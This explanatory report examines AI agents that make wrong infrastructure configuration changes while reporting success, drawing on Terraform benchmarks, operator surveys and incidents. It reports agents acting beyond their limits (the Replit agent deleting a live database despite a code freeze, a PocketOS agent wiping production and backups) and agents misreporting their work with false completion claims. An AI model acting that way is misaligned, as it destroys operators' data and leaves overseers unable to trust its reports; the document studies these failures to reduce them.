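# Confidently wrong AI configuration changes: why operators distrust them, and how checks, owner approval and rollback reduce the risk

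## What a confidently wrong configuration change is

A confidently wrong configuration change is an incorrect change to a computer system's settings that an AI system presents as correct, with no usable signal of doubt. Configuration means the settings that determine how infrastructure behaves, such as traffic routes, the connections a firewall allows, user permissions and the capacity a service may use. Infrastructure here means networks, cloud resources such as rented servers and databases, and data-centre equipment. Operators are the people or teams who keep it running.

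Operators also make configuration mistakes. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) note in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ranked misconfiguration as the top cloud risk in 2024. An AI system can add another difficulty, because its wrong changes may come with the same tidy explanation and report of success as its right ones.

### From request to running system

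An operator can change a cloud system by clicking through a web portal, typing commands, writing a program, or editing text files that describe the infrastructure. The last method is called infrastructure as code. It differs from the others in that the files declare the state the operator wants, and a tool works out the steps to get the cloud from its current state to that one (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*). Terraform is the most popular tool of this kind, and most of the experiments below use it.

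A change then goes through four steps. First, someone requests a result, and an engineer or an AI system edits the files to produce it. Second, the tool compares the files with what already exists and prints a plan, which is a preview of what it will create, alter or delete. Third, once someone accepts the plan, the tool applies it to the real resources. Finally, the result is checked against what was intended. The plan is useful because small edits can have large effects. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an operator switches a virtual machine from the "standard" type to the cheaper "spot" type. The edit changes one attribute in a file, but the tool has to destroy the machine and build another.

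Engineers configure much network equipment by typing commands on each device, and there the steps repeat in short rounds. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on tasks in an emulated network. The system can read the running configuration, apply commands, run diagnostics such as ping, wait for the network to settle, and submit. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves. Checking only whether the commands were accepted would be a poor measure, since a router can accept every line while traffic still takes the wrong path. In one task, steering traffic for a few address ranges requires the right filter lists, metric, router, interface and direction of routing updates, and an error in any of these can spoil the result.

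### Advising and acting

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. When a model is used for advice, a person reads its output and decides what to do with it. A model that acts by using tools over several steps is usually called an agent.

Many systems fall in between. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, sorts them into four levels. At the lowest level, an assistant only retrieves and summarises information. Next, an analyst queries logs and measurements to diagnose a fault. A planner drafts changes and may execute some within tight limits. At the highest level, a controller keeps applying changes and verifying the results by itself. The survey treats permission to propose a change as separate from permission to execute it, so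 a system may write an edit that it isn't allowed to apply.

There is less evidence about systems higher on that ladder. Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated operational systems in the literature up to August 2026: one read-only assistant, seven analysts, and five planners or limited executors. None of the evaluations covered the whole process of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback (restoring the earlier configuration). Companies also run systems they never publish about, so practice may be ahead of the literature.

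An AI that suggests a configuration change is safer than one that applies it only to the extent that somebody reads the suggestion critically. If an engineer pastes in a wrong edit without reading it, the edit does the same damage as if an agent had made it.

### The database rule

A company keeps a database behind a firewall, and someone asks an agent to let in a reporting service that needs to read from it. The service's machines have addresses in the range 10.20.4.0/24. Each address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share. The other 8 bits can vary, so the range contains 2⁸ = 256 addresses.

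The agent opens the database port to 10.0.0.0/8. The /8 leaves 24 bits free, so the range holds all 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 addresses that begin with 10. It includes the guest network, 10.90.0.0/16, where visitors connect their phones and laptops.

Nothing looks wrong with the change. The syntax is valid, the plan shows one rule to add and nothing to delete, and the tool applies it without an error. The agent tests the connection from the reporting service to the database, the test passes, and the agent reports that the reporting service can now reach the database. That is true, but 65,535 other address blocks of the same size can reach it too. Guests would presumably still need a password to read any data, but the company has lost a barrier it relied on. A test from the reporting service cannot reveal this, so someone would have to try connecting from a place that should be blocked.

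The intent of a change is what it should achieve and what it must leave untouched, but the request in this case stated only what to achieve. "Guests cannot reach the database" is an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every change. The blast radius is the systems and users that a wrong change can harm, which here includes the database and everyone who depends on it. The owner is the team accountable for the database, and it may not know about the request.

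The agent here has permission to edit the firewall and chooses too wide a range while trying to do its job. An agent that knowingly exceeds its permission is a different problem, even if it writes the same rule.

### Four standards of correctness

People who call a change correct may mean any of four things:

- It parses: the tool can read the file.
- It can be deployed: the tool can plan the change and the real system accepts it.
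- It does what the requester asked.
- It breaks nothing else.

The database rule parses, deploys and does what the requester asked. It fails because it breaks something else.

Most failures to parse or deploy are easy to notice. Vargas and colleagues had seven models write Terraform files for 17 cloud scenarios. GPT-5.4 passed Terraform's own validation, which tests attribute names as well as syntax, in 85.3% of attempts, and 73.1% of those valid files then produced a plan. Across all models, 346 of the 413 planning failures occurred because the model had declared a variable without giving it a value. Terraform then stops with an error message and changes nothing. Real deployment exposes further failures. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that 42.7% of syntactically correct templates written by models from 2024 and early 2025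 failed to deploy to a live cloud account.

The remaining errors are harder to notice. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) gave three models 186 Terraform tasks and recorded the stage at which each answer failed. The intent test used a small program for each task to inspect the planned infrastructure. The last two columns are calculated from Jouini's counts.

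| Model | Fails validation | Validates but cannot plan | Plans but misses intent | Passes everything | Share of plannable answers that miss intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 26% |

A successful plan is some evidence that an answer is right. GPT-5.4 was right on 62% of all tasks and on 81% of those where its answer could be planned. But its advantage over GPT-4o comes almost entirely from passing validation more often. Among answers that produced a valid plan, about one in five missed the intent for both models, though the comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 also produced valid plans for harder tasks. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, got a similar result when they gave a model structured documentation. 75.3% of its answers were technically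 valid and 62.6% were both valid and right, so about one valid answer in six missed the intent. Both studies build on the same older set of tasks, so they are not fully independent.

Automatic repair makes intent failures an even larger share of the total. When Jouini fed error messages back to GPT-4o and let it retry, validation failures fell from 27 to 8 and planning failures from 19 to 7, while intent failures rose from 9 to 14 because more of the model's answers reached the intent test. An operator would therefore see fewer error messages but more wrong changes that look fine. Some of these failures came from incomplete requests. When Jouini added the text of the intent test to the prompt, which supplied requirements the requests had left out, intent failures fell from 14 to 3. Real requests also leave out requirements, as the database example does.

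In all of these experiments, a model writes infrastructure from nothing, so there is little for it to break. Repairs to existing files are closer to a real change. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) asked three models to fix 50 Terraform files, each with a problem that the security scanner Checkov had flagged. Every repair parsed, but depending on the model and the prompt, only 34% to 52% of single-attempt repairs removed the flagged problem, and up to 12% introduced a new one. In one case, Checkov had flagged unencrypted disks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a valid file that switched off the machine's public internet address but left the disks unencrypted. A hurried reviewer could easily approve this change because it looks like a sensible security measure.

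Chauhan's low figures need careful interpretation. One of the two prompts left out which problem the scanner had found, though the prompt that included it produced worse results on Terraform. On 20 files for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, both Claude models fixed everything at the first attempt. Scanner results are also an imperfect measure of harm. In the tests by Vargas and colleagues, with detailed security instructions in the prompt, Claude Opus 4's files passed Checkov 23.1% of the time and a second scanner, Trivy, 92.5% of the time. A single violation was enough to fail Checkov, so a failure there may be minor. A pass shows only that a file meets the scanner's own rules, and a general-purpose scanner has no record of which addresses one company gives to its guests.

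The most direct measurement of side effects comes from office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 11 models on 201 harmless email, calendar and ticket tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as damage. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the scoring automatically treated the goal as met. On unambiguous tasks the rate was 4.1%, which is the better figure to apply to the database example. Across all tasks, the rate was about twice as high when the item belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when it stood alone or only had outside recipients. Infrastructure is full of such dependencies. It would not be safe to use 4.1% as an estimate for firewalls,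 but nothing in the result suggests that firewalls would be easier.

### Three meanings of confidence

The word "confidently" needs the same treatment, because researchers use "confidence" for at least three different things.

Operators most often meet confidence in the form of assured wording. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) rates language from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (leaving no room for doubt), and ranks "almost certain" above "very good chance". An agent's report that it has finished the job belongs near the top of that scale, even though it doesn't mention certainty. Such reports can change even when the state of the work has not. An experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) removed a tool from the agent's context but kept the true state of the task the same. The agents issued more status reports, some of them correct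 and some of them false claims of completion.

An agent can also express doubt by stopping to ask. The agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* had explicit instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of ambiguous cases they made a change first.

A stated probability is a number that the model writes when someone asks for one, such as "95% sure". It is generated text like the rest of the answer, though it looks more exact than a confidence expressed in words. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models may do better. A model is well calibrated at 95% if the answers it gives that number are right 95% of the time, and checking this requires counting outcomes.

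The third meaning refers to the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. For an answer of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole is the product

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where each p is the probability of that token given the request and the tokens before it. Long answers get low products simply because they are long, so researchers often take the *T*-th root instead. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The product is 0.68 and its cube root is 0.88, two rather different "confidences" for the same text. Either way, the number describes how likely the model was to write those characters. A model could give "10.0.0.0/8" a high probability because that range is common in firewall files, which has no bearing on whether this database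 should be open to it.

These measures do not reliably rise and fall together. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that 30 models expressed with measures derived from their output, and finds that the two are only weakly correlated, on average, across individual answers. Models further trained to follow instructions often expressed more confidence and were worse calibrated. There is also no agreement on which measure to trust. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the measure that appears best can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

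Operators also need to know which claim an agent's confidence in a configuration change refers to. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the reporting service can reach the database because it has just tested the connection. That test is good grounds for its confidence, but not for believing that nobody else can reach the database. If the agent attaches a single confidence figure to the change, the operator can't tell which of these two claims it covers.

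## What surveys show about operators' distrust

In surveys, most operators say they trust AI to analyse their systems and advise them. Far fewer would let it act widely without human approval, though the share ranges from 16% to 48% depending on who asked and how they worded the question. Researchers have mostly asked about errors, trust and autonomy in general, not about wrong changes that AI reports with confidence, so any estimate of how much operators fear that failure is an inference.

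Companies that sell AI or monitoring products publish or distribute much of this research. Small differences in a question's wording can make similar answers look like enthusiasm or alarm, so the exact wording matters as much as the percentages.

### Trust depends on the task

Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, surveys their owners and operators every year. It asks for which tasks they would allow AI to make operational decisions, assuming adequate training on historical data, and respondents tick every task that applies. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, give the results for two years:

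| Task | 2025 (630 answers) | 2026 (613 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Configuration changes ranked last among the tasks in both years. The rise from 14% to 16% means little, because with about 600 respondents a year, chance could shift the figure by four points. The low level is more informative, because respondents were told to assume that the AI had adequate training, and the figure might have been even lower without that assumption.

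The 16% figure refers only to automated changes to mechanical and electrical equipment, according to Uptime's text, so it doesn't show what the same respondents would think of an AI that edits firewall rules or cloud permissions. Some respondents may also have left the option unticked because they had no view, rather than because they would refuse such changes.

About twice as many respondents would let AI control equipment as would let it make configuration changes. Donnellan and colleagues describe the control task as setting parameters within ranges people have defined in advance. These limits may explain part of the gap, because an AI that can only choose a cooling temperature between two safe values can do less harm.

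Answers to a separate question about the benefits of AI in data-centre operations shifted more. In 2025, 51% of respondents chose a lower risk of human error as a benefit, and in 2026 only 40% did. That drop is too big to be explained by chance, unless the mix of respondents changed. Donnellan and colleagues think operators' lower expectations are probably a reaction to repeated reports of errors by AI systems in companies. This is their interpretation, since the question covered only which benefits people saw.

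Few of these operators are likely to be judging from experience. According to Donnellan and colleagues, few organisations have used AI built specifically for data centres, and those that have rarely share their results. The question also doesn't specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have pictured a chatbot and others a cooling optimiser. Commenting on the 2025 results in GIXtools' *Data center survey*, Uptime analyst Max Smolaks said that some kinds of AI suit precise work in critical environments, while others are better at writing documents.

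Uptime Institute's *Uptime’s 15th Annual Global Data Center Survey Results* (2025) reported similar views, with most operators willing to let AI analyse sensor data and predict maintenance, but not change configurations, control equipment or handle staffing. More than 800 owners and operators took part in each year's survey, though not all of them answered the AI questions.

### Errors and trust in network operations

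People who run company networks have more direct experience. In November 2025, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe who work with network-management tools at companies with at least 1,000 employees (McGillicuddy, 2026, *AI-Driven NetOps*).

EMA asked respondents how often the AI they apply to network management gives "false or mistaken insights and recommendations". Among them, 16.6% answered "very often" and 29.9% "somewhat often", which together round to the 47% that McGillicuddy highlights. Another 52% answered "somewhat rarely" or "very rarely".

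The 47% is not an error rate. EMA did not define "often", so an engineer who sees one bad recommendation in ten might choose "somewhat often" while a colleague with the same experience chooses "somewhat rarely". The question covers insights, such as diagnoses, as well as recommendations. A wrong diagnosis wastes time but changes nothing on the network unless someone acts on it.

Among respondents who called their organisation's use of AI a complete success, 30% saw mistakes very often, compared with 10% of those who reported partial success. McGillicuddy suggests that the most successful organisations may be good at catching mistakes and learning from them. They may also use the AI more and so see more of its errors. Either way, an operator who reports many errors hasn't necessarily given up on the tool.

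When EMA asked how far respondents trusted the AI's insights and information, 31.4% chose "completely trust" and 64.2% "somewhat trust", so about 96% trusted it to some degree. Only 3.9% distrusted it, somewhat or completely. It would be misleading to count the 64% as distrustful, because partial trust is sensible for a tool that often makes mistakes.

EMA also asked how ready respondents' organisations were to let their existing AI tools take automated actions on the network "without human involvement". Of the respondents, 47.6% chose "we want to do this extensively", 50% wanted it for low-risk operations only, and 2% did not want it at all. Although the question was about readiness, the answers describe what respondents wanted, and someone could want extensive automation while knowing that their network isn't ready for it.

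More respondents want extensive automated action (47.6%) than completely trust the AI's insights (31.4%). McGillicuddy reports that 69% of those with complete trust want such action, which is about 22% of all respondents (0.69 × 31.4%). So more than half of those who want it, roughly 26% of all respondents, don't completely trust the AI's insights.

EMA also interviewed five people responsible for network tools. One, an architect at a large retailer, would not ask AI to decide on a configuration change but thought it a good option for checks before and after one. Another, at a very large bank, said people were more comfortable with recommendations and analysis. In EMA's survey, 36.7% named change and configuration management among the engineering tasks they most wanted AI to improve, which put it near the bottom of the list. But 50.4% chose resource optimisation, such as tuning which traffic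 gets priority, and an AI that did this by itself would also be changing configuration. Operators may therefore be reacting partly to the term "change and configuration management".

### The 80% who are comfortable with autonomy

A survey by Cisco, which sells network equipment and AI agents to manage it, seems to contradict all this. Desmond (2026) reports in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* that 80% of the survey's respondents are comfortable giving AI a "high or fully autonomous role" in network operations.

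The 80% combines the 56% of respondents who would accept this role only with a person approving the AI's actions and the 24% who would accept it with no human oversight. On the ladder of systems described earlier, an AI that waits for approval before it acts is proposing changes, regardless of the survey's wording. Most of the 80% therefore want human approval, the same safeguard that sceptics want.

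Cisco's result is consistent with Riverbed's, although the two can sound opposed. Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring products, reported in October 2026 that 77% hesitate to let AI decide without human approval. In Cisco's survey, 76% did not endorse action without human oversight. The two companies surveyed different people and asked different questions, so the near match is partly luck.

People's answers also depend on the change in question. Desmond reports that, in Cisco's figures, 82% are comfortable letting AI make certain categories of production changes on its own. If the percentages share the same base, at least 38% of respondents (82 + 56 − 100) want a person to approve the AI's actions in general but would waive this for certain changes. According to ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？* (2026), companies let agents reroute traffic, adjust wireless settings, isolate suspicious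 devices and handle incidents from detection to resolution, among other actions. The harm a mistake could do varies widely among these actions.

The answers line up better once the wording stands next to them:

| Source | What respondents accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Donnellan and colleagues | AI configuration changes to mechanical and electrical equipment | 16% |
| Desmond | AI network actions with no human oversight | 24% |
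| McGillicuddy | Extensive automated action without people (wanted) | 48% |
| Desmond | A highly autonomous role, with a person approving actions | 56% |
| Desmond | Some production changes by AI alone, in some categories | 82% |
| McGillicuddy | Automated action without people, extensively or for low-risk operations (wanted) | 98% |

Nearly everyone in the two network surveys would let AI do something unattended, and a minority would let it do most things unattended. The size of that minority is uncertain because the 24% and 48% figures come from questions about what people are comfortable with and what they want, which is different from deciding what to allow on a real network.

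Workload may also explain some of this comfort. ITmedia reports that companies in the Cisco survey close about 46% of their network alerts without investigating them, and that 57% of respondents say their change management process can't keep up with the speed the business needs. People in that position might accept automation they don't fully trust because otherwise nobody would look at those alerts. This would fit the EMA respondents who want extensive automation but don't completely trust it.

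### Checking Cisco's figures

The research firm Omdia carried out the survey, which Cisco published in two versions. The preview, *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), came out in June and refers to 1,396 respondents. The final report came out on 23 September. ITmedia describes its sample as 1,000 decision-makers in IT and network operations, at organisations with at least 500 employees in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

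Although the final report has 396 fewer respondents than the preview, four headline percentages are the same in both: 80% comfortable with high or full autonomy, 24% with no oversight, 84% expecting an AI-led operation within a year, and 51% with agents in production. This could happen if the missing respondents answered much like the rest, or if the preview's percentages already came from the smaller group. Because both versions describe the same research, the match doesn't count as a replication, but it isn't evidence of an error either.

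The 51% needs more caution because the preview defines it in two ways, first as the share of "AI-using organizations" that have agents in production for network operations, and elsewhere as the share of all organisations. Desmond and ITmedia treat it as a share of respondents. Cisco (2026) went further, claiming in the headline of its September press release that more than half of enterprises "have already moved to AgenticOps", its name for operations run by agents. Desmond puts the share of respondents who use AI in network operations at three-quarters. If the 51% covers only these users, the share of all organisations is about 38% (0.51 × 0.75), so the headline is wrong.

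A similar comparison casts doubt on the 84%. If 75% of respondents use AI in network operations and 84% expect to have AI-led operations within twelve months, at least 9% of respondents expect to go from no AI to AI-led operations in a year. Some companies may manage that, but it is more likely that the 84%, too, is a share of AI users only, or that respondents took "AI-led" to mean something modest.

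Cisco's preview also calls the conditions of trust "unanimous" across all 1,396 respondents, and lists approval gates among them, alongside explanations, policy limits, a way to override the AI and audit records. This is hard to reconcile with the 24% who endorse full autonomy with no human oversight. These respondents may want approval gates for some changes but not most. Otherwise, one of the two claims is too strong.

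### Who paid and who answered

Cisco opens its preview by dismissing the question of whether enterprises will trust AI agents, and argues that a consensus on autonomy has already formed. A few weeks later, Cisco executive Tom Foottit described customers differently. He says of telecom operators in RCR Wireless' *The Agentic Network* (2026) that "most of our customers want to see that open loop", meaning that the system recommends an action and a person checks it before anything happens. Foottit was talking about telecom companies and the survey covers organisations more broadly, so both descriptions could be true. His description is closer to the 56% figure than to the headline.

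Cisco also owns Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports that 83% of 2,050 IT operations and engineering respondents are concerned about unintended consequences of AI agents. Cisco's other survey finds customers ready for its agents. The two findings are compatible, because a person can be comfortable with an agent that needs approval and still worry about what it might do. But each survey stresses the attitude that suits the product Cisco is selling, since readiness supports sales of agents and concern supports sales of monitoring software.

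Summaries by third parties can depart further from the data. Gigamon and Broadcom both sell tools for observing networks, and both have promoted the EMA research. Gigamon hosts McGillicuddy's full report. Broadcom published a blog post about it that differs from the report on several points:

- Broadcom says most respondents answered "no" when EMA asked whether they were ready for automated action without people. In McGillicuddy's report, 2% said they didn't want it at all. Broadcom's version works only if "low-risk operations only" counts as a no.
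- Broadcom describes active use of AI by network teams as rare. McGillicuddy reports that 59% of respondents said their organisation had adopted vendors' AI features for daily operations. Among adopters, 77% said their staff used the features extensively.
- Broadcom says a majority admitted that they struggle to validate AI outputs. In the report, 39% rated their organisation very effective at evaluating AI and 48% slightly effective, while about 5% called it ineffective.
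- Broadcom says that even willing respondents lost confidence once they took error rates into account. McGillicuddy reports no question that measured such a change of mind.

Broadcom's blog post is a poor source for what operators told EMA. Its conclusion that companies should invest in observing their networks before they adopt AI may still be good advice. McGillicuddy also found that people with more confidence in their network data had more success with AI.

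Respondents' jobs can skew a survey's results as much as its sponsor can. Engineers and architects in the EMA survey were more likely than managers and executives to report AI mistakes. In the same survey, 86% of executives said staff used vendors' AI features all the time, compared with 72% of engineers, architects and other technical experts. Riverbed also found specialists warier than leaders. Cisco and Omdia surveyed decision-makers, so their figures probably lean towards management's view. People who deal with the errors directly can better judge how often they happen, though not necessarily whether the system is worth having.

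### What operators let AI do

Operators' attitudes are a weak guide to what they deploy. In a 2025 survey by the Network Automation Forum, a community of network engineers, only 1.52% of respondents had fully autonomous remediation, in which the system fixes faults without a person. Cisco's figure for agents in production is 51%.

Several differences could explain this gap. Cisco's survey is a year newer, and agents have improved quickly. Cisco surveyed decision-makers, while the Forum's community builds the automation. Most importantly, an agent "in production" need not be fully autonomous. Desmond describes the 51% as using agents to take corrective action in real time, but an agent that restarts one wireless access point and needs a person's approval for everything else might fit that description without counting as fully autonomous remediation. The Forum's figure is probably the better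 guide to how many networks ran remediation without approval in 2025, though it may now be out of date.

People can also skip review without deciding to give AI autonomy. Spacelift, which sells a platform for managing infrastructure as code, reported in June 2026 that 33% of respondents would apply AI-written infrastructure code without reviewing it. The figure reflects what people said they would do, so the true share could be lower, or higher if some were embarrassed to admit it. A company could require a person to approve every change while a third of its engineers were prepared to approve changes without reading them. Survey answers in favor of human approval therefore don't measure how well people review changes, especially once approval fatigue sets in.

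Spacelift's survey also produced a figure of 93% for an "AI-caused incident", which is easy to mistake for a failure rate. If it counts organisations that have had at least one incident, it grows with the number of changes they make. Suppose that one AI-written change in 100 causes an incident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident in *n* changes is then

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

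and it reaches 93% at about 265 changes. A busy team could get there in a few months with an AI that was right 99% of the time. The figure also depends on what respondents call an incident and how they decide that the AI caused it. An engineer who approved a bad edit without reading it could reasonably blame the AI, the review or both. To estimate risk, an operator needs the number of AI-made changes, the number that went wrong and how severe each failure was.

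### What operators are worried about

A person can refuse to let AI change a network for reasons that have little to do with error. McGillicuddy's data separate some of these. EMA asked which business issues and which technical issues had made it harder to benefit from AI, and respondents could choose several:

| Issue | Share |
|---|---|
| Security or compliance risk | 46.1% |
| Cultural resistance or lack of trust | 28.4% |
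| Limited ability to audit or verify what the AI produces | 27.3% |
| Poor AI quality (bad insights) | 16.4% |

Security worries are the most common, but only some of them concern wrong changes. McGillicuddy explains that some companies fear vendors will use their data for training, or don't want to send it to the cloud, while others fear that AI mistakes will open vulnerabilities, as in the example of the database rule. IT-Online's *Network to the fore as agentic AI adoption takes off* (2026) reports a Cisco survey of more than 3,400 senior IT and networking decision-makers, in which 61% said they were holding back from scaling AI until they had more confidence in its security. That survey covers AI projects of every kind, and the obstacles it found include attacks that use AI, so the 61% figure doesn't measure fear of configuration errors.

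More EMA respondents named the difficulty of verifying the AI's output than named bad output itself, even though 47% of the whole sample saw mistakes often. One explanation is that mistakes nobody can check for are riskier than visible ones. Similarly, 56% of Splunk's respondents say they cannot measure qualities such as how good a model's responses are. These respondents may not believe that their AI is often wrong, but they have no way to find out, so better monitoring would help them more than a better model.

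The surveys give less evidence about fear of blame. EMA's option "cultural resistance/lack of trust" might include it, but the option also covers engineers who prefer to log in to devices and type commands, as one interviewee described. In their questions about AI, neither Uptime nor EMA asked who would be held responsible for a failed change. Fear of blame gives people a separate reason to insist on approval, and more accurate AI would not remove it. An engineer who will have to explain an outage might want to see each change even if the AI made fewer mistakes than colleagues do.

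The survey questions also don't cover confident error. EMA asked about "false or mistaken" insights, but not whether the AI had sounded sure of them. Splunk's survey comes closest, with 85% of respondents saying that visibility into AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) is important. But respondents can consider that visibility important without fearing hallucinations, and the question isn't about configuration.

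What people ask vendors for is indirect evidence that operators can't tell good AI output from bad by reading it. When EMA asked how vendors could best earn trust in their AI, 50.4% wanted to know which systems or logs an insight came from, 44.5% wanted access to the data so that they could confirm the insight themselves, and 42.6% chose confidence scores. A careful engineer would ask for the same things from any new tool, so these requests support the inference but don't prove it. Only the confidence score depends on the AI's own assessment, and it would help with a confidently wrong change only if the score was low.

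## How AI systems come to make wrong changes and report success

An AI system makes a confidently wrong change when it relies on a false assumption about the infrastructure and none of its later checks would reveal the mistake. The assumption can come from missing information, an old document, the wrong target, an incomplete request or misleading tool output. These causes can overlap, and people also contributed to the incidents below.

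### Where the errors come from

An agent often works from files that describe the infrastructure, and these files may be out of date. Suppose a Terraform file gives a website four servers. One busy night, an engineer raises the number to twelve in the web portal and forgets to update the file. The next day, someone asks an agent to add a server. The agent changes the 4 to a 5, Terraform removes seven servers, and the agent reports that it has added one. Anyone who read Terraform's plan before it was applied would have seen the drop from twelve to five.

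A small pilot by Yang and colleagues suggests how much knowledge of the live state matters. Their Terraform agent succeeded in all of its attempts to create virtual machines but only 33% of its attempts to update them. They attribute this to the record of existing resources, which was too long for the model to process at once. An agent that used the cloud provider's web portal, which displays the current settings, succeeded in 33% of creation tasks and 67% of updates. The pilot had only three update tasks and used models of the GPT-4 generation. Newer models can process much longer records, but that doesn't help if the record is missing or wrong.

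Models also get parameters wrong. Cloud providers rename and retire settings, and a model that learned from older text may use the old name or make one up. In the same pilot, wrong attributes and invalid sequences of commands caused many of the failures. The tool usually rejects such mistakes, so an outdated value is more dangerous than an invented name. If an old guide lists 10.1.1.53 as the address of the company's name server, which translates names into addresses, a router will accept that address even if the server is no longer there.

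Amazon's shopping site had an incident with a similar cause in early 2026. According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Accounts differ on how far AI contributed to the site's other outages. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but a later version omitted it. Amazon says only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

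A correct change can also be made in the wrong place. Companies usually keep a test copy of their systems, often called staging, alongside the live one, called production. Resources in both may share names, and a single login or variable may determine which copy a command reaches. If someone asks an agent to empty the test system's message queue while the terminal is still logged in to production, the agent will empty the live queue and every command will succeed. The startup PocketOS lost its live database and backups in 2026 after an agent's error in staging reached production. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the PocketOS founder blames the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. The agent's access token worked across environments, and the hosting company's interface let one call delete everything without confirmation.

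Sometimes the agent has the right target and accurate information, but the request leaves out a requirement. For example, an agent asked to cut storage costs might shorten the time the company keeps its logs from 400 days to 30. If a contract in a lawyer's files requires the company to keep payment logs for a year, the agent cannot discover this by reasoning alone. It would have to ask, or someone would have to record the rule where a check can use it.

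Tool replies can also mislead an agent. Suppose an agent wants to delete an old load balancer, which spreads traffic across several servers, and first searches for anything that still uses it. The search runs in the wrong region and returns an empty list, which the agent takes to mean that nothing uses the load balancer. It then deletes the load balancer, which thousands of customers depend on. Bilal and colleagues point out that agents combine interpretation and execution in one flow, so a misread dashboard can lead to a change that affects availability. An agent may go straight to its next command after a surprising result that might make an engineer stop and check.

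These errors would do less damage if the agent then ran a test that could reveal them. Agents tend to test what the requester asked for, as in the database rule example. An agent asked to repair a broken connection between two services might switch off certificate checks, which machines use to verify each other's identity. The connection would then work, the test would pass and the agent would report a repair, although an impostor could now pose as either service. In the website example, a test that loads the home page would pass with five servers in the morning, but the site could still fail under the evening's traffic.

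### Why the doubt goes unexpressed

An agent could end its report with "I couldn't check whether anything else uses this." Training may make such sentences rare.

Developers train models partly by scoring their answers and making the kinds that score well more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I'm not sure" both score 0. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

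p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which is better than 0 whenever *p* is above zero. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than an honest admission of doubt. Students guess in multiple-choice exams for the same reason when wrong answers carry no penalty.

A penalty of *c* points for wrong answers changes the expected score of a guess to p − c(1 − p). This is positive only if

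p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50% for a 1-point penalty, 90% for a 9-point penalty, and 99% for a 99-point penalty. A wrong firewall rule on a live network can easily do a hundred times as much harm as a right one does good, while a question takes somebody a few minutes to answer. Scoring without a penalty therefore trains a model to answer in many cases where an operator would want it to stop and ask.

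Pass-or-fail tests of configuration work have the same weakness. In Jouini's experiment, a model that replied with a question about a missing requirement would have produced no valid Terraform, so its answer would presumably have counted as a failure. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions will tend to favour the version that always answers, even though the test itself doesn't train the model.

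Human ratings may also discourage doubt if raters prefer complete, assured answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports poorer calibration in instruction-trained models, which would fit this explanation. However, the comparison can't isolate the cause because such training changes many things at once. The scoring argument shows that some kinds of reward discourage doubt, but it is uncertain how strongly they affect the agents that companies now use on infrastructure.

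An agent can also report success wrongly because it generates the report from the text it has available, usually the request, the commands and the replies. If every command succeeded, the agent will probably report success, even if the commands were the wrong ones. The false claims of completion in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* are some evidence that an agent's report can differ from what it did. Operators should therefore check a report of success even when the agent has no record of failure.

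### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than 100 hours building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

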